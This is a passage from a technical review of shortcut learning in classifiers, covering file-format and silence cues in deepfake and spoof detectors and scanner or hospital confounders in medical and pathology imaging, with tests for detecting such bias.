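The networks had also learned cues other than silence. With the silence trimmed, the CNN's error rate was only 0.7% on a development set made with the same six kinds of attack as the training set. The evaluation set contains thirteen kinds of attack, most of them absent from the training set. Silence therefore seems to have contributed much of the networks' apparent ability to recognise new kinds of fake.

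It is less certain that the networks used the length of the silence. Recorded silence also contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may not imitate well. Trimming the silence removes both cues, so the rise in errors does not show how much each contributed. Müller and colleagues accept the noise as legitimate evidence, and it could meet the criterion if genuine and fake speech went through the same recording chain. Length does not meet it, because anyone can add or cut silence. The researchers recommended keeping silence in such collections but distributing it evenly between genuine and fake recordings.

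### Making a detector look perfect or worse than useless

The silence in ASVspoof was an accident, but Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, deliberately added other cues to the same collection to see whether detectors would use them. They altered every training recording of one class and left the other class alone. In the test set, they altered either the same class, which kept the link between alteration and label, or the opposite class, which reversed it.

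The paper gives identical results for its two neural networks in every condition, which looks like a copying error, so the table shows only the third detector, a Gaussian mixture model (an older statistical method). Each cell gives the equal error rate when the genuine training recordings were altered, then the rate when the fake ones were.

| Alteration | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
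| MP3 compression | 0.00%, 0.00% | 99.99%, 97.85% |
| Added white noise | 0.00%, 0.01% | 99.98%, 99.99% |
| Changed loudness | 7.61%, 7.83% | 8.44%, 9.00% |
| Pauses replaced by digital silence | 2.40%, 0.57% | 81.67%, 90.53% |
| Coarser rounding of the signal (µ-law) | 0.41%, 0.38% | 78.79%, 82.02% |

The detector was mediocre on the unaltered collection, with an error rate of 7.92%. With MP3 compression, it seemed perfect as long as the link between compression and whether a recording was real or fake stayed the same. When the link was reversed, the error rate was close to 100%, which means the detector ranked nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every real recording. As with the reversed scanner test, unfamiliarity alone cannot explain this result, so the detector must have learned to use the compression.

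These links were as strong as possible, because the alteration affected every recording in one class and none in the other. The experiment shows how a detector responds to such a link, but it doesn't measure how often real collections contain one. Loudness had only a small effect, which shows that a detector doesn't use every available difference, though another detector might react to loudness more. The researchers also used a regression to analyse how each alteration changed the scores, a method that Sahidullah and colleagues later developed further.

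### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

Collections of generated images often contain an accidental version of this experiment, because photographs from the web are usually JPEG files, while researchers tend to save generated pictures as PNG, a format that loses no detail. Similar mistakes predate modern image generators. In 2013, researchers noticed that the forged photographs in a tampering collection had different JPEG quality from the untouched ones, as Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*.

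In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a large collection of real pictures and pictures from eight generators. The real pictures come from ImageNet and are JPEG files of many sizes, mostly saved at quality 96 out of 100. The generated pictures are PNG files in four fixed sizes. Researchers usually train a detector on pictures from one generator and test it on pictures from the others.

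The researchers trained ResNet50 detectors on the original files and then compressed the generated test pictures. Even compression at quality 95 made the detectors call many of them real. This could have happened because compression made the fakes look like the real training pictures, or because it erased the generators' traces.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers compressed real faces from FFHQ, a collection of PNG files. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the original PNG files as real. After compression, the figure rose to 94.8% at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. Real photographs contain no generator traces for compression to erase, so compression itself made the detector more likely to classify an image as real.

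Size was another cue. The detectors resized every picture to 224 pixels across, which removes more detail from a real picture about 450 pixels wide than from a generated one of 256. Detectors made more mistakes on real pictures close in size to the fakes they were trained on. The one trained on BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 pixels wide, recognised most real pictures but did poorly on very small ones.

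To correct the training data, the researchers kept only real pictures saved at quality 96 and compressed the fakes to match. They also restricted the real pictures to sizes near 512 pixels, used generators with 512-pixel output, and balanced the number of pictures of each subject. These changes reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. The table gives the average accuracy across the GenImage generators for ResNet50 and for Swin-T, a network with a different design.

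| Generator used in training | ResNet50, original data | ResNet50, corrected | Swin-T, original data | Swin-T, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3% | 83.4% | 74.9% | 86.8% |
| Wukong | 71.6% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| Average | 71.7% | 82.7% | 74.1% | 85.8% |

The improvement surprised Grommelt and colleagues. Every GenImage subset has the same difference in format, so the shortcut should have helped the original detectors on new generators. They suggested that corrected data force a detector to learn more robust traces. They also suggested that generators trained on JPEG files imitate compression, so the original detectors may have learned to separate real compression from one generator's imitation of it.

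The correction did not improve every score. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which produces images of the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Their earlier scores on Wukong probably depended partly on image size.

Many developers try to solve the problem by compressing randomly chosen training pictures. Grommelt and colleagues point out that this makes photographs and generated pictures more alike but not equal. A photograph that was already a JPEG gets compressed twice and a generated picture only once, and double compression leaves its own traces.

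### Making fakes from the real pictures

A more thorough approach is to make each fake from a real picture, so that the two share content and size. Guillaro and colleagues, who built the detector B-Free, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate 51,517 photographs with almost no visible change. They also made versions in which the generator replaced an object or only part of the picture was synthetic.

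The researchers compared this approach with other ways of making the training fakes. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on real pictures and accuracy on fakes.

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the real pictures | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Reconstructed by compressing and decoding the real pictures | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated by Stable Diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
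| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| Full method, with more varied changes | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Making fakes from the real pictures raised balanced accuracy by almost 20 points but barely changed the AUC. The detector trained on described pictures already ranked most fakes above most real pictures, but its scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. The later gains came from more varied fakes as well as better matching, so the 34.5-point improvement cannot all be credited to removing shortcuts.

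Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that reconstructed pictures can still differ from the originals in a way that misleads detectors. JPEG compression removes fine detail from a photograph, and the reconstruction program tends to put some back. The fake therefore has more fine detail than the real picture, and a detector can use this difference to tell them apart even though they look identical.

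SAFE, an existing detector, classified 93% of such reconstructions as fake. That share dropped sharply when the researchers removed a little of the finest detail. They took this as evidence of a shortcut, though the finest detail could also contain real traces of generation.

Their remedy replaces the finest detail in each reconstruction with that of the original photograph. It then blends the two pictures:

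mixed picture = r × real picture + (1 − r) × reconstruction

where r is a random share between 0 and a chosen maximum. The result still contains traces of reconstruction, but it differs from the original in fewer other respects.

The researchers tested detectors on a version of GenImage in which every fake was a JPEG at quality 96. SAFE scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, while NPR scored 51.5% and AIDE scored 61.2%. The new method scored 95.5%. The older detectors had trained on other collections, so unfamiliar generators may explain part of their failure. The researchers' own network trained on ordinary reconstructions is a fairer comparison. It scored 86.2%, so matching the fine detail and blending the pictures added about 9 points.

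Chen and colleagues also object that B-Free does not match the file formats of real and generated training pictures. The omission seems to have done little harm, because B-Free's scores stayed fairly stable under light and moderate JPEG compression in a later test.

Another limitation is that a detector trained on fakes from a single reconstruction program learns real traces of forgery, but only of some kinds of forgery. Fake fingers made of a new material pose a similar problem. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on reconstructions from Stable Diffusion's decoder and another on pictures restored by SRGAN. The first did better on images from diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, and the second on images from the older family of networks that includes SRGAN. Training one detector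 on both sets of fakes gave a disappointing compromise, so the researchers trained two specialised detectors and a small network to combine their evidence.

Even when all pictures are saved in the same way, a detector may examine the wrong part of them. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studies photographs in which AI has replaced one region, all saved through the same JPEG process. Detectors still relied on traces spread across the whole picture. These traces come from the editing program, so they meet the criterion, but a detector that relies on them may not be able to recognise the replaced region.

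### Where image detectors stand in 2026

Format differences still affect new research. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that most detectors lost substantial accuracy when its researchers saved the PNG fakes in four test collections as high-quality JPEGs. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the researchers found that all the real pictures in one of their own test collections shared one JPEG table and all the generated pictures shared another, so a program could have sorted them perfectly from the file headers alone. They acknowledged that their detectors might have collapsed on a second collection because they had lost a compression cue.

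A difference in file format between real and fake images can distort some of a study's conclusions without affecting others. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that strong compression seemed to improve one detector, because the real pictures in GenImage were already JPEGs and the fakes were not. When the researchers gave both classes the same initial compression, the gain in AUC fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of what remained came from one generator. The ranking of generators by difficulty did not change.

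In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) distinguish a biased detector from one that is merely less accurate on compressed images. They measure how far an alteration such as compression moves the average scores of real pictures and of fakes, where 0 means real and 1 means fake. If compression only hides evidence, the average for real pictures should rise towards 0.5 and the average for fakes should fall towards it, so the two shifts roughly cancel. If both averages move in the same direction, the detector treats compression as a sign of one class.

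To test whether compression affects detectors' scores, researchers trained detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes. When only the photographs in the training set were JPEGs, compressing the test pictures lowered the average score by 0.49 for real pictures and 0.57 for fakes. When both classes were randomly compressed in training, the average score rose by 0.08 for real pictures and fell by 0.03 for fakes.

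Ricker and colleagues tested how six published detectors responded to changes in compression, size, rotation and colour. All six showed some bias. On one pair of collections, AIDE's accuracy improved as compression increased, even though its scores for both classes moved towards "real". Accuracy alone would have made this bias look like a strength.

Ricker and colleagues also left out the Adobe Firefly pictures in Synthbuster, a collection that several teams had chosen because its pictures were supposedly uncompressed. The Firefly pictures had been JPEGs before someone saved them as PNG files, so the fakes had been compressed and the photographs had not, the reverse of the usual pattern. In tests by Chen and colleagues, balanced accuracy on the Firefly pictures was 10.3% for SAFE and 24.8% for AIDE, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector that treats compression as a sign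 that a picture is real would produce such scores. But both detectors also did badly on pictures from DALL·E 3, which Ricker and colleagues did not exclude, so compression may not be the whole explanation.

Detectors have improved considerably on corrected data. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the researchers gave the fakes in GenImage the same JPEG quality as the real pictures, then blurred, resized or recompressed the pictures in 14 ways. Their new method averaged 92.1% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for GAPL and 90.6% for the method of Chen and colleagues. It did worse than both of the others when the pictures were half their original size or had a JPEG quality below 80, so it is not the best choice for every use.

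Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) describe a broader test in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, a contest with 108,750 real pictures and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. They generated the fakes from descriptions of real pictures and matched the two classes in resolution, shape and JPEG quality. They also distorted half the test pictures with one to five random changes, such as blur, noise and compression.

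The winning team's AUC was 0.997 on undistorted pictures and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team scored 0.995 on undistorted pictures but only 0.834 on distorted ones. A nearly perfect score on undistorted pictures is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will handle pictures that people have edited or shared.

File format is a much weaker explanation for these scores than for those on the original GenImage. Some differences in compression history may remain, because a photograph from the web may have been compressed several times, and matching its final JPEG quality does not reproduce the earlier rounds. The organisers reserved most of the best generators for testing, but entrants could add their own training data. The winners used pictures from commercial systems such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, so the contest was not purely a test on unfamiliar generators. Gushchin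 and colleagues conclude that the problem is not yet solved.

Compression still causes errors, even in detectors tested on the newest generators. In *DailyBench* (2026), the researchers' own detector scored close to 100% on Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2 under light compression. At JPEG quality 50, it scored 81.7% on FLUX.2 and 73.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers attribute such losses to compression removing the fine traces that detectors commonly use.

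## How have scanners and hospitals misled medical image classifiers?

Medicine has the best-controlled evidence on acquisition shortcuts. Hospitals usually record which machine took an image, and doctors can often confirm a diagnosis by other means, so researchers can vary how strongly machine and disease are correlated and measure how a classifier's output changes.

### Pneumonia, fractures and refried beans

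*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so the correlation (φ) between which of these two hospitals an image came from and its diagnosis was nearly 0.5.

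A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A second network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

The lower score in Indiana could have been an ordinary loss of accuracy on unfamiliar equipment, so Zech and colleagues resampled the training images to make the two hospitals differ only in how common pneumonia was. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on test images from those hospitals but not on those from Indiana, because the network had learned to use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

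In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 17,587 hip X-rays. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, and another network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. On a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient traits such as age and sex, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.67. When the test set also balanced hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as urgent, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The researchers balanced many variables at once, so the result does not show how much the scanner alone contributed.

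Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from a different source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that the resulting networks relied on confounders. They also warned that a test at a new hospital may miss the problem, because the same shortcut may work there too. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites their finding as evidence that strong scores can come from shortcuts. Hashemi and Hall's criminality study had the same flaw of taking each class of images from a different source.

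Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The task should be impossible, but the networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Eating habits differ between regions and groups of people, so any trace of the clinic or the patient's background in the image would help the networks predict them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* uses the example to argue that associations found by a network are not causes and need extraordinary scrutiny.

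### Two devices of the same model

The most detailed experiment concerns photoacoustic imaging, which sends short laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light gives off ultrasound, which the device turns into a picture. How much light blood absorbs at each wavelength depends on how much oxygen it carries, so pictures taken at several wavelengths can help reveal poor circulation.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. They mounted three over a water tank and recorded more than 45,000 frames. No patient was present, so any differences came from the machines and their set-up. The devices differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the signal from the membrane at the probe's tip.

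The researchers then used images of the calves of 295 people, taken with devices 1 and 2 at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. About half of these people had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. The disease was almost equally common among people imaged with either device (φ of about 0.05), so the researchers could create stronger links between device and disease by choosing whom to include in training.

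They first tried to remove the differences between devices with five corrections.

| Trace in the images | Correction |
|---|---|
| 32 of the 256 sensors on device 2 responded slightly too early | Shift their signals to match neighbouring sensors |
| Electrical interference left ring-shaped patterns, especially on device 1 | Estimate the repeated pattern and subtract it from the outer sensors |
| Random noise varied | Average eight successive frames |
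| Four sensors on device 1 were broken, which left streaks | Fill in their signals from working neighbours |
| Skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper on device 2 | Move the picture so that skin is always at the same depth |

The difference in skin depth may have come partly from how much fluid the operators put behind the membrane and how hard they pressed.

To measure how much the images depended on the device, the researchers used the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It looks at every pair of people and checks whether those who share a device also have more similar images. The normalised version (nHSIC) runs from 0, for no dependence of the kind it measures, to 1:

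nHSIC = ‖ZᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖ZᵀZ‖)

X is a table with one row of numbers per image, and Z is a column of device labels, such as 1 and −1. The calculation first subtracts each column's average from its entries. The superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns so that the two tables can be multiplied, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction grows with the difference between the two devices' average images, and the bottom adjusts for how much the images vary. If each image were a single number, nHSIC would be the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 would give 0.36.

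Correction lowered the nHSIC for device from 0.440 to 0.189, while the value for disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. The corrections therefore removed a large part of the device trace without much apparent harm to the signs of disease. Even so, the corrected images still depended more on the device than on the patient's health or sex. The value for sex was 0.067 before correction and 0.103 after it.

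A network can easily identify the device even when this value is low. Suppose each image has 100 unrelated numbers that all vary equally, and one of them is always 1 for device 1 and −1 for device 2. The other 99 numbers dilute the measure to about 0.1, but a rule based on the informative number identifies the device correctly every time.

A network trained to identify the device from the corrected images had an AUC of 1.0 on people it had not seen, whether it received all six wavelengths or only one. Bender and colleagues then cropped the images to progressively smaller areas. On 3 mm squares of tissue, about 1% of the original area, the AUC was still 0.98 with all six wavelengths. With one wavelength, it was 0.89 on 6 mm squares and 0.74 on 3 mm squares. The 0.74 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85) but above chance. Traces of the device must be spread through the image,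 so cropping out the visible streaks and rings cannot remove them all.

The two devices shared a model name, but according to the specifications that Bender and colleagues list, device 2 was a newer version with a more transparent membrane and better shielding against interference. The researchers acknowledge that two units of the same version might be harder to tell apart, and they recommend repeating the experiment with such units. The result still shows that anyone pooling data can't treat two machines as interchangeable just because they share a model name.

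### When the device goes with the disease

Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers at nine levels of correlation (φ) between device and disease. Every training set had 96 people, half from each device and half with the disease. A negative φ means the disease was more common among people from device 2. At a φ of −0.5, for example, the set had 36 healthy people and 12 patients from device 1, and 12 healthy people and 36 patients from device 2. A developer who checked only that both devices and both diagnoses were equally common would have missed any correlation between them.

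The researchers trained five networks for each φ and averaged their answers. They tested all of them on the same 64 people, with 16 for each combination of device and diagnosis. To predict performance at other values of φ, they changed how much each group counted. The share of patients correctly detected, for example, is

sensitivity = (1 + φ)/2 × S₁ + (1 − φ)/2 × S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the shares detected on devices 1 and 2. If a classifier detects 50% of patients on device 1 and 80% on device 2, its sensitivity is 65% when φ is 0 and 80% when φ is −1, because all the patients are then on device 2. The classifier hasn't changed, only the mix of people.

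The table gives some of the AUC values from Bender and colleagues.

| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = 0.5 | Test φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −0.75 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

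The networks trained without a link scored about the same on every test. Those trained at −0.5 scored higher than these networks on a test set with the same link (0.82 against 0.76) but lower on a balanced one (0.68 against 0.77). As in the two-scanner example, an ordinary random split would have made the model that did worse on balanced data look better. When the link was complete in training, the networks behaved exactly like a rule that uses only the device.

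Individual cells in the table are imprecise because the test group was small. For example, the 0.34 has a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.54, which includes the score expected from guessing. The evidence is the steady change along each row and down each column. Even a weak link of −0.25 produced a visible slope, and a link of that size could arise by chance in a small study.

The errors also differed between the two devices. Networks trained at −0.5 recognised healthy people 50 percentage points more often on device 1 than on device 2, a difference of eight of the 16 people in each group. They detected disease 31 points less often on device 1, a difference of five people. They tended to answer "healthy" for device 1 and "diseased" for device 2, as expected from their training data. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, contradicting the reported differences.) For networks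 trained without a link, the gaps were 7 and 13 points, small enough to be chance.

Such a classifier would make sick patients scanned on device 1 more likely to go home untreated and healthy people scanned on device 2 more likely to have needless tests.

The researchers also applied nHSIC to the features inside the networks. In every case, early layers depended more on device than on disease. When the training data had no link between the two, deeper layers depended less on device and more on disease. When the link was strong, dependence on device grew in deeper layers. Stojnić and colleagues had found the same pattern with JPEG settings in ordinary photographs. Balancing the training data therefore limited the device's effect on the final answers but did not remove device information from the features. A developer who reused the earlier layers for another task could bring the problem back.

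A second type of network, SwinV2, also became more biased as the link grew. Its printed AUC values match those for the first network, apparently because of a copying mistake, but separate results showing its errors by device support the trend.

Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the shortcut so readily because the device was easier to recognise than the disease. Their unbiased networks reached an AUC of only about 0.77 for disease. A weak link between device and disease might matter less if the disease were obvious or the device traces were fainter.

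The risk remains even with a single device, because sensors wear out, staff replace parts and manufacturers update software. If researchers image patients first and healthy volunteers a year later, the age of the machine can predict the diagnosis.

### Hospitals in tissue slides

Laboratories prepare microscope slides by cutting tissue into thin slices and staining them to make the cells visible, then scan the slides. Each step varies between hospitals. Developers now often start from pathology foundation models, which process a slide in small patches.

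In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten such models. They selected 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres, with each type represented by several centres. For each patch, they found its 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. Their Robustness Index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, counted over all patches. If a patch typically had 30 neighbours of its own type and 40 from its own centre, the index would be 0.75.

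Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, the lowest of the models de Jong and colleagues discuss, although it was meant to improve on an earlier model that scored 0.84. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Even with Virchow2's features, the classifier identified the centre more accurately than the cancer type.

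The researchers then examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. All five centres had supplied images of breast and colon cancer, so for these cancers about 20% of the neighbours behind a wrong answer would have come from the patch's own centre if centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, which means the classifier was often matching patches by laboratory instead of by tissue.

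De Jong and colleagues describe no rule for excluding patches from the same slide from a patch's neighbourhood, so some of this effect could come from recognising the slide rather than the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) shows that slides can be recognised even when they all come from one hospital. On nine prostate slides from nine patients, features from seven models identified the slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Every model was also worse at grading cancer on a new slide than on new patches from a familiar one. For HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 59.7%.

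HistoEncoder identified slides most accurately, but it was also the best at grading cancer on new slides. A model can therefore strongly encode an image's source and still grade cancer comparatively well. Slides from different patients also differ biologically, so accuracy at identifying slides does not measure laboratory traces alone.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended de Jong's work with a larger benchmark, PathoROB. They tested 20 models on four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate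 the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

PathoROB uses a revised Robustness Index. It excludes neighbours that match a patch in both class and hospital, or in neither, because they cannot show which of the two matters more. The index is the share of the remaining neighbours that have the same biological class as the patch but come from another hospital. It runs from 0 to 1, so it is not comparable with the 1.2 for Virchow2. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher. BIFOLD adds that models trained on both images and text reports were among the best.

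### How far normalisation and batch correction helped

Stain normalisation changes the colours of each image to match a reference. Batch correction removes average differences between hospitals from the features. Kömen and colleagues found that these methods reduced the risk of errors considerably. But as Ebbert and Della Corte note in describing the study, even using both did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

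*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) compared two common stain normalisation methods, Macenko and Reinhard, and found that Reinhard gave less protection against shortcuts. In the most extreme condition, where a slide's source completely predicted its class in training, several models still had an AUC near 0 after Reinhard normalisation, as Bender's most biased networks did when the link reversed.

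*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, a widely used batch correction that adjusts the average and spread of each hospital's features. Across six foundation models, ComBat often improved results on CAMELYON16, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, but nearly always worsened them on the breast cancer dataset TCGA-BRCA.

A likely reason is that a correction can remove part of the disease signal along with the hospital signal. If 80% of patches from one hospital show a tumour and 20% from another do, the difference between the hospitals' average features includes some of the difference between tumour and normal tissue. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but these become harder to separate from hospital differences as the link between hospital and disease grows stronger. De Jong and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty,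 because hospitals treat different patients and the features that encode hospital and disease probably overlap.

Training the foundation model itself further may help more. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this training raised the Robustness Index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366.

### A margin for every image

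In July 2026, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens proposed a measure that addresses some weaknesses of the Robustness Index in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They point out that the index ignores how close neighbours are, gives only one score for a whole collection, and leaves out any patch whose nearest neighbours all match it in both respects or in neither. On Camelyon, the main collection they studied, fewer than half the patches contributed to the score for every model, and for one model fewer than 10% did.

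Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. It finds the five closest patches that share the tissue class but come from another hospital, and the five closest that come from the same hospital but belong to another class. It then compares their average distances:

margin = (distance to same hospital, other class − distance to same class, other hospital) / (sum of the two distances)

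If these distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive margin means that tissue class matters more than hospital around that patch, and a negative margin means the opposite. The calculation excludes patches from the same slide so that the margin doesn't reflect a model merely recognising the slide.

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 models. On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was negative for seven of them. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between CONCH and Hibou-L. Both told tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy, but CONCH had a median margin of 0.20 and Hibou-L had one of −0.44.

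Even Virchow2, one of the best models, had a margin of zero or less on 12.9% of patches, and every model had a negative average margin on its worst tenth of patches. Training on tissue did not guarantee robustness. A version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours.

The researchers tested whether the margin predicts shortcut learning by training simple classifiers on each model's features while strengthening the link between hospital and class. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.88 and 0.93 across three collections. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 on hospitals or collections absent from training, where unfamiliar images also cause errors.

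For choosing between models, the new margin adds little to the old index, which predicted these losses about as well. On Camelyon, measuring how accurately a classifier could identify the hospital ranked the models in nearly the same order. Unlike the index, the margin can show which images are at risk. Researchers could check, for instance, whether low scores cluster in one kind of tumour, though Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this use. The method requires a label for each suspected confounder. The label "hospital" combines staining, scanning and other differences, so a low margin does not show which of them is responsible.

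### What carries over to forensic images

The same mechanism should apply to forensic classifiers, because it doesn't depend on disease. The medical results also show that a forensic laboratory could be falsely reassured by equal totals for each scanner and class, devices that share a model name, or images that look alike after correction.

The numbers from medical imaging do not carry over to fingerprint scanners. A photoacoustic device has a laser, a membrane and 256 sensors, all of which can vary, and it takes pictures at several wavelengths. A live fingerprint scanner usually produces one grey image, and the traces it leaves in that image may be fainter. Stain normalisation is no use for live scans because they involve no staining. The nearest equivalent to staining is probably the ink on old fingerprint cards.

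The tasks also differ in difficulty. When software compares two good prints of the same finger, the ridges are strong evidence, so a network has less to gain from using traces of the scanner. Matching different fingers of one person, or spotting a fake made of an unfamiliar material, is harder and closer to Bender's disease task. Matching poor crime-scene marks may be too, since they contain less ridge detail.

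In medicine, unlike in forensic science, the source of an image can be legitimate evidence. A doctor at a hospital where a third of chest X-rays show pneumonia has good reason to suspect it more readily than a doctor at a hospital where it is rarer. A fingerprint examiner should not consider which office a print came from, because a court expects the comparison to rest on the ridges. If the court hears separately where the print came from, a score that includes the source could also count the same fact twice.

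## Which tests show that a model depends on how the image was made?

Five kinds of test can help show whether a classifier depends on traces of how an image was captured. In rough order from weakest to strongest evidence, they are a probe for the device, a model that receives only the suspected artefact, a test on a new device, a test set scored separately for each combination of device and label, and an experiment that changes how the same subject is captured.

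In the two-scanner example from the first section, 800 of 1,000 prints followed the pattern (class A on scanner 1, class B on scanner 2) and 200 broke it, so φ was 0.6. If a model gets 85% right on a test set with the same proportions, the laboratory can't tell from this figure whether the model relies on the ridges, the scanner's traces or both, so it needs further tests.

### Probing for the scanner

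The laboratory trains a probe to name the scanner from the frozen model's internal features, then tests it on prints from new people.

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues examined a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans, using 1,880 scans from 41 centres. The network was right about the disease in 74% of test scans. When the researchers replaced and retrained only its last layer, it identified the scanner model (one of 19) in 79% of scans, the centre in 71% and the patient's sex in 75%. Always answering "male" would have been right about sex in 65% of the test scans.

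The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between true and predicted diagnosis runs through another variable (the indirect effect). For the centre predicted by the probe, the indirect effect was about as large as the direct effect (1.50 against 1.49). For the scanner, it was smaller (0.73 against 2.00). This suggests that the network used the centre, but the probe and the diagnosis draw on the same features, so a real sign of disease that also helped the probe predict the centre would count towards the indirect effect.

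A probe's failure to identify the scanner or hospital is only weak reassurance, because a more flexible probe might succeed. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied models that grade liver scarring from MRI. They adjusted the measurements so that each had the same average and spread on every scanner. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00. In a second experiment, on tissue slides, a similar adjustment left a linear probe no better at identifying the hospital than a probe with no features. A linear probe only adds up weighted features, so it has little information to use once the averages match. The slides could still have contained traces that a random forest would find.

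### Encoding is not use

A successful probe doesn't prove that a model depends on how the image was made, because the model can retain information it doesn't use in its final decision. Pritha and colleagues compared 13 sets of features and found no significant relation between how easily a classifier could identify the scanner from the features and how well the model worked on a scanner that wasn't in the training data.

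*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) goes a step further and compares the weights of the classifier with those of the probe. A network's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. A scanner probe does the same with its own weights. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights, w and v, is

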